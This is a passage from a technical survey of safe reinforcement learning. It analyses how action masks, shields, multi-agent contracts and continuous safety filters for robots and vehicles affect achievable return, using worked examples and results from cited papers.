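Even a slightly overcautious mask can have a large effect. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide can reach its goal in 10 steps through a passage 90 cm wide, or in 16 steps through a detour 120 cm wide. It receives a reward of 100 on arrival and nothing before, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the short route is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4 and the detour 100 × 0.99¹⁶ = 85.1. The mask forbids any move that would bring the robot within a certain margin of a wall.

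| Margin on each side | Best permitted route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 cm | Passage | 90.4 |
| More than 15 cm, up to 30 cm | Detour | 85.1 |
| More than 30 cm | None | 0 |

A margin of up to 15 cm does not reduce the return. At 16 cm, the margin closes the passage and lowers the return by 5.3 points, or about 6%. More training cannot recover this loss, because the robot never enters the passage and so never collects data showing that it is safe.

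The percentage depends on the six extra steps and the discount factor, not on the length of the original route. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same detour would reduce the return by 47%, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

Whether this loss is avoidable depends on how accurately the robot drives. If it never drifts more than 10 cm off course, the passage is safe, and a 20 cm margin loses 5.3 points without making the robot any safer. If it can drift by 20 cm, it might hit the wall, so the detour is the best safe route and the 5.3-point loss is necessary. Engineers who don't know how far the robot can drift can't tell whether the loss is avoidable.

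Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this uncertainty by collecting data. Their shield keeps the probability of breaking a safety rule below a chosen limit. It estimates a range for each unknown transition probability from samples and then assumes the worst values in those ranges. For instance, if none of N test drives through a passage ended in a crash, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the crash probability is

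1 − 0.025^(1/N).

That is 31% after 10 drives and 3.6% after 100. If the limit is 5%, the shield has to keep the passage closed until the robot has completed 72 drives without a crash. The real number is higher, because the confidence level has to cover all the shield's estimates at once.

The bound on the lost return has separate terms for errors in the estimated probabilities and for a loose calculation of the risk. In tests on three small simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state, the shields met their safety limits. When samples were few, the agents lost a lot of reward, or the data were too poor to build a shield. With many samples, the agents did nearly as well as those whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents whose shield treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward when data were scarce, but they frequently broke the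 safety limit.

### A bound for imperfect rules

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, limit the loss of optimality that an imperfect rule can cause. Their method, SAILR, estimates how likely each action is to lead to a later failure if a backup policy, such as braking, takes over afterward. If the agent's action is riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold η, the backup takes control. For the learning algorithm, the run ends at that point with a reward of −1. After training, the agent acts without the rule.

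Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ). Let π be any policy chosen for comparison, and let P be the probability that it would trigger the rule, with later steps counting for less. If training gets within ε of the best return in the modified problem, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε.

The argument has three steps. Write J̃ for the return in the modified problem, where an intervention ends the run.

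1. When π triggers the rule, it loses at most the penalty of 1 and all the reward still to come, so J(π) ≤ J̃(π) + (1 + 1/(1 − γ))P.
2. Training came within ε of the best possible, so J̃(π) ≤ J̃(π̂) + ε.
3. Removing the interventions and their penalty never lowers a policy's return, so J̃(π̂) ≤ J(π̂).

Putting these together gives the bound, because 1 + 1/(1 − γ) is at most 2/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the probability P that the rule would interrupt the comparison policy is 1%, the trained policy loses at most 2 points plus ε. The best safe policy never triggers a rule that blocks only actions leading out of the safe set, so in that case P is zero and the loss is at most ε, which agrees with Oh and colleagues.

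The bound is much less useful when the rule blocks the best route every time. Suppose the robot would enter the closed passage on its fifth move. P is then 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, and the bound allows a loss of 190 points, more than the highest conceivable return. With the goal reward scaled down to 1 to fit the assumptions, the detour actually lowers the return by 0.05. The bound is loose because it assumes that an intervention eliminates all future reward, but the robot only has to take a longer route.

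Wagener and colleagues also bound the probability that the trained policy fails once the rule is gone. If η is zero and the risk estimates are never too low, this probability is at most the backup's own failure probability plus ε. A positive threshold can add as much as η/(1 − γ) to the bound, so at γ = 0.99 even a threshold of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points. The ε term can also be large for a probability, because it is measured on the scale of returns, which go up to 100. A training error of 0.5 is half a percent of the highest return, but it lets the failure probability rise by 50 percentage points. Raising the penalty from 1 to 50 would cut this to one point, but it would also loosen the bound on the return, because the factor multiplying P in the first step would rise from 101 to 150.

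Every state must also keep at least one action that doesn't trigger the rule. Otherwise the best policy in the modified problem may still run into interventions, and it would be unprotected in those states when the rule is removed after training. This probably happened in a test with a simulated running robot, the "half-cheetah". With a simple rule based on the predicted height of one body part, the robot had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe without the rule. Rules based on planning several steps ahead avoided this problem, with returns similar to CPO's and far fewer violations during training.

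Wagener and colleagues identify the least restrictive rule among those with a zero threshold and the safest possible backup. It uses the lowest achievable failure probability after each action, and lets the agent explore everything that any other rule in this group would permit. In problems where some risk is unavoidable, it is the counterpart of the most permissive safe mask.

### One controller or many learners

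The theorem of Oh and colleagues is about a single agent, but that agent can be a controller that chooses joint actions for a whole fleet, because the proof doesn't depend on how many vehicles an action moves. At the crossing, the controller can therefore still achieve the safe optimum of −5 under the most permissive joint mask.

The best safe policy is harder to learn in a larger fleet. Brorholt and colleagues simulated a line of ten cars, nine of which learned to follow the car ahead as closely as was safe. Each car had three possible accelerations, so a central controller had 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions to choose from. All the cars had shields and none crashed. Random driving had an average cost of 71,871, and the central controller did only slightly better, even with more training. Separate policies for each car brought the cost down to 26,435. A central controller could have copied those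 policies, so most of its excess cost came from failing to learn a better policy.

When agents learn separately and at the same time, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so the assumption of fixed transition probabilities fails. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's return can change even if its own policy and the physical environment stay the same. The filter doesn't remove this problem, so the theorem no longer guarantees that each agent converges or that it ends up near the safe optimum.

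*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that agents that learn separately often perform satisfactorily in practice, although they may fail to converge outside a few special settings. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when each agent runs its own Q-learning, it is still an open question which assumptions ensure convergence and what the agents converge to. Policy-gradient methods are guaranteed to converge under mild assumptions, but only to a local optimum.

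Even with a perfect filter, the robots can settle into a local optimum that is worse than the safe optimum. Suppose robot A carries an urgent load, so the team loses three points for each step until A arrives and one point for each step until B arrives. Letting A go first scores −9, and letting B go first scores −11. Suppose also that the robots have settled on B going first, and that the filter stops A whenever both try to go. If A alone tries to go first, the filter stops it and nothing changes. If B alone starts to wait, both robots wait and the team loses more. Neither robot improves the score by changing alone, although the filter would permit the better plan if they changed together.

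Losses of this kind also occur without a mask. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compared agents acting separately with the best central plan for maintaining a four-component system. When the system needed all four components to work, the agents lost 0.3% on average. When one working component was enough, they lost 10.3%, because the value of repairing one component then depended on the state of the others.

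If the fleet starts in the safe set, a central filter keeps it there however the agents choose their actions. The agents therefore never collide, even if they act at random or their policies never converge.

The experiments of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues show safety and performance diverging in this way. Two robots learned to cross each of four grid maps with CQ-learning, a method in which agents take each other into account only where they detect conflicts. The table gives the average number of steps they needed after 1,000 training runs, when they still made random moves 5% of the time.

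| Map | Optimum | No shield | Central shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 |

The shielded robots never collided, while the unshielded ones collided on every map. The shield also shortened the routes on three maps, but on the MIT map the shielded robots still took 10 steps more than necessary. Some of those extra steps come from the random moves. The unshielded robots took even longer routes there, which suggests that much of the rest comes from incomplete learning.

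Training the agents one after another restores the fixed environment, so single-agent convergence results apply to each agent. In the line of cars, each car reacts only to the one ahead, so Brorholt and colleagues trained the front car's follower first, froze its policy, trained the next car, and so on. But each car minimised only its own distance to the car ahead, even where a different choice would have helped the cars behind it. The result is Pareto-optimal under certain conditions, meaning that no change can help one car without harming another, but the sum of the distances may not be the lowest possible. The method also requires that no two agents depend on each other, so it cannot be used for the crossing.

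Opponents pose a different problem because they have no interest in a joint plan. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to run past the other to a touchdown line. Here an action counts as safe only if it keeps the robot safe whatever its opponent does. They prove that if neither player can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. As before, a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so any profitable switch to a safe policy would also have been available in the filtered game. The guarantee covers only opponents that also play safely.

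This stricter definition of a safe action would make a team perform much worse. At the crossing, neither robot could enter the centre if the other might enter at the same moment, so both would wait forever, whereas a joint mask lets them finish with −5.

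## What is lost when each agent has its own mask

A joint mask needs something to coordinate the agents' choices before any agent moves, such as a central controller or a round of messages. Tripakis and Amato (2024) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* that agents may lack such a link, by design or because it has failed. Each agent then needs its own mask, which it can apply without knowing what the others are about to do. Every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe, which can rule out the best safe joint action.

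Adalat and colleagues illustrate the problem using two agents that each pick 0 or 1. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team's reward is highest at (1, 0). Suppose the rewards are as follows.

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent 1 picks 1 | 10 | unsafe |

A joint mask keeps three joint actions, so the team can earn 10. If each agent has its own mask instead, the mask permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Agent 1 can't pick 1, because agent 2 might pick 1 as well, and agent 2 can't pick 1 for the same reason. Only (0, 0) is left, so the team earns 2, which is 8 less than it can earn with the joint mask. The first step at the crossing has the same structure, with 1 for going forward and 0 for waiting.

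### Rectangles and the right of way

These masks are stricter than they need to be, because each one ignores the fact that the other agent also has a mask. Let Rᵢ be the set of actions that agent i's mask permits in some state. The agents can combine these actions in any way, so together the masks permit the joint actions in

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

For two agents, R is a rectangle in the table of joint actions, after reordering the rows and columns if necessary. A factored mask assigns one such rectangle to each state, where every Rᵢ is nonempty and every joint action in R is safe.

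In the example, {0} × {0} can grow in two ways. The rectangle {0, 1} × {0} lets agent 1 pick either action and restricts agent 2 to 0, giving agent 1 the right of way, and the team can earn 10. With {0} × {0, 1}, agent 2 has the right of way and the team can earn at most 6. No safe factored mask permits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), because it would have to let each agent pick 1, and both might do so at once.

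Rectangles of the same size can allow different best scores. At the crossing, suppose A has entered the centre and B is still in the north. The only unsafe joint action is for A to wait while B goes. Two rectangles that exclude it each contain two joint actions. In one, A must go and B may do either, so B can follow at once and the team scores −5. In the other, A may do either and B must wait, so the best score is −6.

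More agents can make the restriction much tighter. If ten robots surround a junction with room for one, there are 11 safe joint actions, because either no robot enters or exactly one does. A factored mask can permit only two of them, since only one robot can have a choice. The mask loses even more under a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. Any agent with a choice could make the number odd, so for ten agents with two actions each, a factored mask can permit only one of the 512 safe joint actions.

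A single safe joint action, however, is already a rectangle. If every agent sees the full state, masks that permit only the best safe plan lose nothing, even if they allow very few joint actions. Such a plan needs no randomness in the finite, fully observed team problems that Adalat and colleagues study. But a designer usually has to choose the masks before anyone knows the best plan.

### Growing masks from one safe joint action

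In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described how to split a central shield into individual masks. For each state of the shield and each observation possible there, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks any joint action that the central shield permits. Each agent's mask starts with that agent's part of it.
2. It considers adding one more action to one agent's mask, and lists the new joint actions that the agents could then take.
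3. It adds the action if the central shield permits all of these joint actions and the agents could still work out the shield's next state from what they observe.
4. It repeats this for every other action of every agent.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0) in the two-agent example. Letting agent 1 also pick 1 adds only (1, 0), which is safe, so the algorithm allows it. Letting agent 2 also pick 1 would then add (0, 1) and the unsafe (1, 1), so the algorithm rejects it, and only agent 1 can pick 1. If the algorithm starts from (0, 1) instead, it has to reject 1 for agent 1, which rules out (1, 0), the joint action worth 10. The algorithm doesn't use rewards, so whether it keeps the optimum depends on an arbitrary choice of starting joint action.

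The condition on the shield's next state matters when the rule depends on the past. For example, suppose several agents each control a valve and can see the water flow but not the other valves' settings. Water doesn't always flow through an open valve, so an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether another agent's valve is open and may lose track of the shield's state.

If the joint actions permitted by the central shield form a rectangle in every state, and the agents can always identify the shield's state, splitting the shield into separate masks loses nothing. Otherwise, the method guarantees only that the masks are safe and permit at least one joint action. The agent with the right of way must also leave the others a safe action in the next state.

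Melcer and colleagues tested the masks on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used, with two robots that had to swap places. Each robot had five actions, for a total of 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.30 of them on average, and the individual masks permitted 22.07, about 5% fewer. This average weights every relative position equally, including the many in which the robots are too far apart to collide, so it is a poor measure of what is lost in encounters where the right of way matters.

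The returns are more informative. The table gives the averages and standard errors of ten training runs.

| Map | Fixed start: central shield | Fixed start: individual masks | Random start: central shield | Random start: individual masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 |
| MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 |
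| SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 |

No robot using either kind of mask collided. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind is consistently better, but the individual masks did worse in six of the eight comparisons. With random starts on Pentagon and SUNY, the difference is more than twice its standard error. This looks like a modest loss on some maps, though the experiment can't show how much of it comes from caution and how much from the learning gap.

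Splitting the shield took under 30 seconds on a laptop, but the method needs a central shield to split. Even for these two robots, that shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicate and unreachable ones.

Melcer and colleagues later trained masks without a model, and this training also has to select one rectangle of joint actions. The masks could satisfy the safety condition by permitting only one action per agent, leaving the extra network D to account for all the other safe joint actions. The training objective therefore includes a small term that lowers D wherever the individual masks already permit a joint action, which encourages the masks to permit more.

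### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield, but a mask computed for one agent alone may not exist. In their line of cars, no mask for a middle car, however cautious, can stop the car behind from hitting it. A crash damages both cars and brings them to a standstill, and a car in that state can no longer guarantee its distance to the car ahead.

Their solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for proving that a system is correct one part at a time. The designer orders the cars, starting at the back. The last car's mask guarantees that it never hits the car in front of it. When the algorithm computes the next car's mask, it assumes this guarantee and ignores crashes from behind. That mask in turn guarantees that its car never hits the one ahead, and so on up the line. Because each proof relies only on earlier ones, the argument isn't circular. The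 coordination happens while the algorithm computes the masks, so the cars don't need to exchange messages on the road.

Individual masks take far less time to compute than a central shield. With two controlled cars behind a third, the researchers stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum allowed distance from 200 to 50 metres, the shield took 78 minutes and the individual masks took 3 seconds. For the full distance, one mask took 6.5 seconds, and all nine followers in a line of ten cars could use a copy.

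When each car has its own mask, the car in front is always free to brake, and the follower must leave room for it. Suppose two cars drive at 10 metres per second. Once a second, each chooses whether to hold its speed or brake at 2 m/s², and neither can reverse. If the front car starts to brake while the follower holds its speed for one more second, the follower ends up 10 metres closer by the time both have stopped. The follower's mask must therefore forbid holding speed at any gap of 10 metres or less. A joint mask could let the cars drive 1 metre apart, because it would only have to stop the front car from braking alone. In this task a shorter distance means a lower cost, so the larger gap required by separate masks raises the cost.

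Promises can also be stricter than the safety rule. The researchers' other example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with a 50-litre tank. No tank may overflow, and the two that supply the plant's consumers may not run dry. One of these two units can't keep its tank from running dry on its own, because its outside supplier can't cover the highest demand. It needs the units that feed it to have something in their tanks, and those units depend on others. So every unit promises never to run dry, although the safety rule would allow eight of the tanks to be empty.

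With these masks, units that trained one after another reached an average cost of 172, against 292 for a central controller. Both used the same masks, so the gap reflects how well they learned. Nobody could compute a central shield for the plant or the ten cars, so we don't know how much performance the more cautious individual masks lose in these examples. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that a central shield might permit better policies. They also leave it to the designer to find suitable promises, which they call "an art".

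### Promises that rely on one another

An order isn't always available, so Adalat and colleagues drop the order and let agents rely on one another's promises in both directions. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a contract. In the two-agent example, a contract in which agent 2 always picks 0 lets agent 1 pick 1 safely, so the team can earn 10 again.

In a task called Pressure Plate, for example, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through the doors to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. A mask that accounts for anything the holders might do has to keep the runner from going through the doors, because a holder could step off its plate and shut the runner in. If the holders commit to staying on their plates, the runner's mask can let it through.

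Circular promises are risky. At the crossing, A could prove that it is safe to go if B gives way, and B could prove that it is safe to go if A gives way. Each proof is correct, but if both robots act on them, they collide. Adalat and colleagues therefore check the whole contract at once. They certify it if two conditions hold:

- The promises together imply the team's safety rule.
- From the start, the agents' masks can keep all the promises for ever.

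A program checks the second condition using the deletion method for computing safe sets, with one change. A state survives a round only if it has a rectangle of joint actions that all keep the promises and lead only to surviving states. A single joint action counts as a rectangle, so this change deletes no extra states and restricts only which joint actions the masks can permit together. The safety proof is then by induction. If every promise has held so far, no permitted joint action can break one at the next step.

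Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from the contract and its observations. It doesn't need to know the other agents' masks.

### When contracts recover the optimum

Different contracts can give different agents the right of way, so the researchers build a library of certified contracts before training. During training, a bandit algorithm chooses among them. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs and balances trying new options against using the best one so far. Here each option is a contract. The agents train under it for five or ten runs, and the algorithm records the team's average return. Older results count for less, because the agents keep improving. After trying every contract once, the algorithm picks the one with the highest value of

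average return + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C),

where N_C is the discounted number of times it has used contract C, and N is the sum of these numbers over all contracts, or 1 if the sum is smaller. A larger β means more exploration. The agents change contracts only between runs, so they are never halfway through one set of promises when another takes over.

The recovery theorem says when this approach can reach the safe optimum. Write Π(C) for the policies that take only actions permitted by the masks of contract C. Let π* be a deterministic policy that achieves the safe optimum, and suppose that the library contains a certified contract C* with π* in Π(C*). Then

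max J(π) over all contracts C in the library and all policies π in Π(C) = J*_safe.

Every policy that obeys a certified contract is safe, so none can do better than the safe optimum. The policy π* obeys C*, so that optimum can be achieved under C*.

The condition on the library is hard to satisfy. In the two-agent example, the agents can't get more than 6 if the library's only contract makes agent 1 always pick 0. A contract whose masks permit only the actions of π* would satisfy the condition, but writing it deliberately would require already knowing the best policy. In practice, the program searches through short promises and may not find a set that fits a good plan. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the bandit algorithm will settle on the right contract, or that the agents will learn the best policy under it.

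### Six tasks, and three where ordinary masks fail

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods on six simulated tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. The methods included agents that learn independently, agents that share information during training, central controllers and methods that limit expected violations. Some had ordinary shields, and two used contracts. Each ordinary individual mask had to be safe whatever the agent's teammates did.

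| Task | Safety rule | Contracts tried | Contracts certified | Ordinary individual masks exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland (trains) | Avoid deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector (routing) | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Let robots with requested shelves pass | 1,369 | 16 | No |
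| Pressure Plate | Keep a way back for the runner | 2 | 1 | No |

In Connector, an agent has no action that would keep a teammate off its reserved route. In the warehouse, an empty robot and the loaded robot behind it may have to take matching actions in the same step, and the empty robot has no action that is safe whatever the loaded robot does. For Pressure Plate, the researchers gave the shielded agents without contracts a substitute mask that kept the runner from ever entering the doors.

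Adalat and colleagues say these three tasks have no factored shield, but they use the term only for masks that must hold against every possible teammate. Contract masks are also factored, in the sense of a safe rectangle, and exist in all three tasks.

In the tasks with ordinary individual masks, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those masks and came close to a shielded central controller. This supports the claim that contracts recover lost coordination, but the evidence is limited. The paper shows the returns only as curves, and only the car task has a rule about collisions. None of the 15 methods expands masks from a safe joint action as Melcer and colleagues do, so it remains open how much contracts add to a simple right of way. Some tasks also had few contracts for the bandit algorithm to select from. Pressure Plate had a single certified contract, and no task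 had more than two retained contracts that were stricter than the safety rule itself.

### Agents that see different things

The methods so far assume that each agent can work out its mask from what it sees. If an observation fits several states, the agent may take only actions that its mask permits in all of them:

mask of agent i after observation o = the actions in Rᵢ(s) for every state s in which agent i might observe o.

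This set can be empty even if every state has a safe rectangle. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example with two agents and two states. In one state the agents must pick the same action, and in the other they must pick different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the masks always hold agent 1 to action 0, agent 2 needs action 0 in one state and action 1 in the other, so it has no action that is safe in both. If agent 2 always picks action 0 instead, agent 1 can pick the safe action in each state.

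The choice of rectangle in one state therefore affects which rectangles will work in others, and there are too many combinations to try. Melcer and colleagues write the problem as a logical formula and pass it to a solver. The formula requires one rectangle for each state and at least one permitted action for each observation. Finding masks for agents with different observations is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Their method always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure when suitable masks exist.

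They tested it in a task called Flashlight, where two agents must move at every step and can see only neighbouring squares. Switching on a flashlight extends an agent's view to five squares for one step, and then the light has to recharge. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Grid and recharge time | Masks without memory | Masks with one step of memory | Central shield |
|---|---|---|---|
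| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 |

One step of memory helped in every case, because an agent that has just seen the other can rule out many positions. On the small grid, the individual masks still did worse than the central shield, and the gap widened as the light took longer to recharge. The central shield serves only as a comparison here, since it uses information that the agents don't have.

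Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent a longer memory. The designer writes a sequence of safe sets of states, with branches and loops. A program turns this sequence into a small machine for each agent, which tracks every situation that fits the agent's observations so far. For each set of safe joint actions, the program picks the rectangle with the most joint actions.

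Memory can help even agents that see nothing. In one example, two blind robots must reach their targets without meeting. Their observations never change, so a mask without memory would have to permit the same actions at every step. Machines with memory can count steps, so they can guide the robots through a fixed sequence of three safe moves.

The researchers compared two shields on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, where robots chose at random among their permitted actions. The cautious shield uses a single rectangle for all the states the team might be in. The permissive shield uses a separate rectangle for each combination of observations, so each rectangle has fewer states to cover. "Failure" means the shield could not offer a robot any action that was certain to be safe.

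| Robots and range of view | All reach targets: no shield | All reach targets: cautious shield | All reach targets: permissive shield | Failure: permissive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 2 cells | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 robots, 1 cell | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 robots, blind | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 robots, 2 cells | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 robots, 1 cell | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

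Without a shield, 72.7% of runs with two robots and 96.9% of runs with three ended in a collision. Neither shield allowed any collisions, but the cautious one mostly made the robots stand still. The permissive one did far better as long as the robots could see enough. However, it sometimes fails to leave a robot any action that is guaranteed to be safe, which is a serious weakness because the robot still has to do something. The tests counted two robots entering the same cell as a collision, but not two robots swapping cells.

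On a 3 × 3 grid, robots that trained under the cautious shield reached their targets only slightly more often than robots that moved at random under it. The robots that did best either trained under the permissive shield or trained without a shield and received the permissive one afterwards.

### When a stricter mask raises the return

Adalat and colleagues argue that an agent should not always have the most permissive mask available, because a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn. In terms of the three gaps, a stricter mask can never lower the price of caution, but it can shrink the learning gap by more than it raises that price.

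In the crossing where robot A carries an urgent load, the robots could get stuck on letting B go first under a central filter, which scores −11 instead of −9. If A has the right of way, B must wait at the first step. This forbids a safe joint action that the central filter permits, but A no longer has to guess what B will do, and going at once is clearly better for A than waiting. The team can then find the plan worth −9. Giving B the right of way would instead put that plan out of reach.

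Experiments by Melcer and colleagues in 2022 fit this explanation. They trained two particles with momentum that could see their relative position but not their relative speed. From random starts, particles with individual masks had an average return of 80.5 ± 1.4, compared with 70.8 ± 1.7 for those with the central shield, even though the central shield permitted more joint actions. When the particles could also see their relative speed, both groups averaged 94.6.

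Melcer and colleagues suggested a reason in 2024. An individual mask always treats the same observation the same way, but a central shield may permit an action at one moment and block it the next because of something the agent can't see, such as another agent's choice. To an agent that learns on its own, the environment then seems to keep changing.

But the 2024 experiments didn't reproduce the advantage for the particles. With discounted returns and 50 runs per method, the 2022 masks scored 26.0 ± 3.2 and the central shield scored 29.7 ± 3.8, so there was no clear difference. The large Flashlight grid gives better evidence for the masks. With a recharge time of two steps, masks with memory scored 57.2 ± 2.4 and the central shield scored 16.9 ± 14.3. At three steps, the central shield's results varied so much that the masks' lead could be due to chance, and on the small grid the central shield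 scored higher every time.

Adalat and colleagues don't test the effect separately, since they never compare a strict and a permissive contract in isolation. Their foraging task does show that a contract can be certified safe and still lead to low rewards. The library contained such contracts, so the researchers set β to zero to keep the bandit algorithm from returning to them.

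## Continuous motion: correcting a command

The masks described so far remove actions from a finite list. A vehicle's speed or steering angle can take any value within a range, so there is no list to remove actions from. A designer could create one by allowing only certain values, but ten values for each of six motors make a million combinations. The list can also leave out the best command. If a robot can safely drive at up to 0.79 m/s and its list goes up in steps of 0.2 m/s, the fastest speed left after masking is 0.6 m/s, about 24% below the limit.

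Three methods keep the full range of commands. Replacement overrides an unsafe command with a backup, such as the emergency braking in MAMPS. Projection overrides it with the nearest safe command. Continuous action masking reshapes the policy's output so that it can produce only safe commands.

### Finding the nearest safe command

To project a command, the filter needs a formula that tells safe commands from unsafe ones. Control engineers often use a control barrier function h(s), which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits a command a if

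∇h(s) · f(s, a) + κh(s) ≥ 0,

where f(s, a) is the rate at which the state changes under that command and κ is a positive constant. The first term is therefore the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative.

For two robots whose policies propose the commands u_A and u_B, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

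minimise ‖a_A − u_A‖² + ‖a_B − u_B‖², subject to the condition on h.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* uses this form for pairs of drones. Both drones solve the same problem, so they reach the same answer, and each carries out its half.

The paper's Crazyflies, which are small quadrotors, can speed up or brake by at most 0.5 m/s² and have to stay 0.5 metres apart. Suppose two of them fly towards each other along a line, with a distance d between them and a closing speed c. If both brake fully, the closing speed drops by 1 m/s every second, and they come another c²/2 metres closer. A suitable barrier function is therefore

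h = d − 0.5 − c²/2.

At d = 1.4 metres, with each drone flying at 0.5 m/s, c is 1 and h is 0.4. Let a_A and a_B be the drones' accelerations towards each other. The distance shrinks at rate c and the closing speed grows at rate a_A + a_B, so h changes at rate −c − c(a_A + a_B). With κ = 1, the condition becomes

−1 − (a_A + a_B) + 0.4 ≥ 0, or a_A + a_B ≤ −0.6.

If A's policy commands an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and B's commands zero, the sum is 0.8 m/s² too high. Lowering each command by 0.4 m/s² gives the smallest sum of squared corrections, so A brakes at 0.2 m/s² and B at 0.4 m/s².

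This is more cautious than necessary. The drones get new commands every 0.1 seconds, and if they followed their policies until the next command, h would still be about 0.28 and they could still stop in time. A perfect filter would therefore leave their commands unchanged. With κ = 5, this filter would too, but it would then have to brake harder later. The condition also assumes continuous correction, so a filter that acts only ten times a second needs a small extra margin.

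### Fitting the policy's range to the safe region

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe three continuous masks. Their "ray mask" shrinks the full range of commands towards the centre of the safe region until it fits inside:

a_safe = m + (λ_safe / λ_full) · (a − m).

Here m is the centre of the safe region. λ_safe and λ_full are the distances from m, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe region and to the edge of the full range. Suppose a robot can drive at 0 to 2 m/s, but only speeds up to 0.8 m/s are currently safe. Then m is 0.4 m/s, and for any a above m, the ratio λ_safe/λ_full is 0.4/1.6, or one quarter.

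| Policy's command (m/s) | After projection | After ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The ray mask changes safe commands as well as unsafe ones. But the policy can still reach every safe speed with some command, so the mask doesn't lower the best possible return.

The "generator mask" describes the safe region as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of line segments. For example, three segments in a plane can make a hexagon. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each segment, which determines how far to move along it.

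The "distributional mask" most closely resembles a masked softmax. It sets the probability density outside the safe region to zero and rescales the rest. The policy gradient should include the gradient of the rescaling factor, but this is too hard to compute, so Stolz and colleagues treat the factor as a constant. The mask therefore changes the sampling but not the gradient, and they suspect that the resulting bias slowed learning.

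They tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks, using ten random seeds. In Seeker, an agent has to get around a circular obstacle to a goal. Two tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to stay below a limit on its total power, so the mask there is unrelated to collisions. The table gives average returns. "Replacement" means replacing each unsafe command with a random safe one.

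| Method | Seeker | Quadrotor, 2D | Quadrotor, 3D | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

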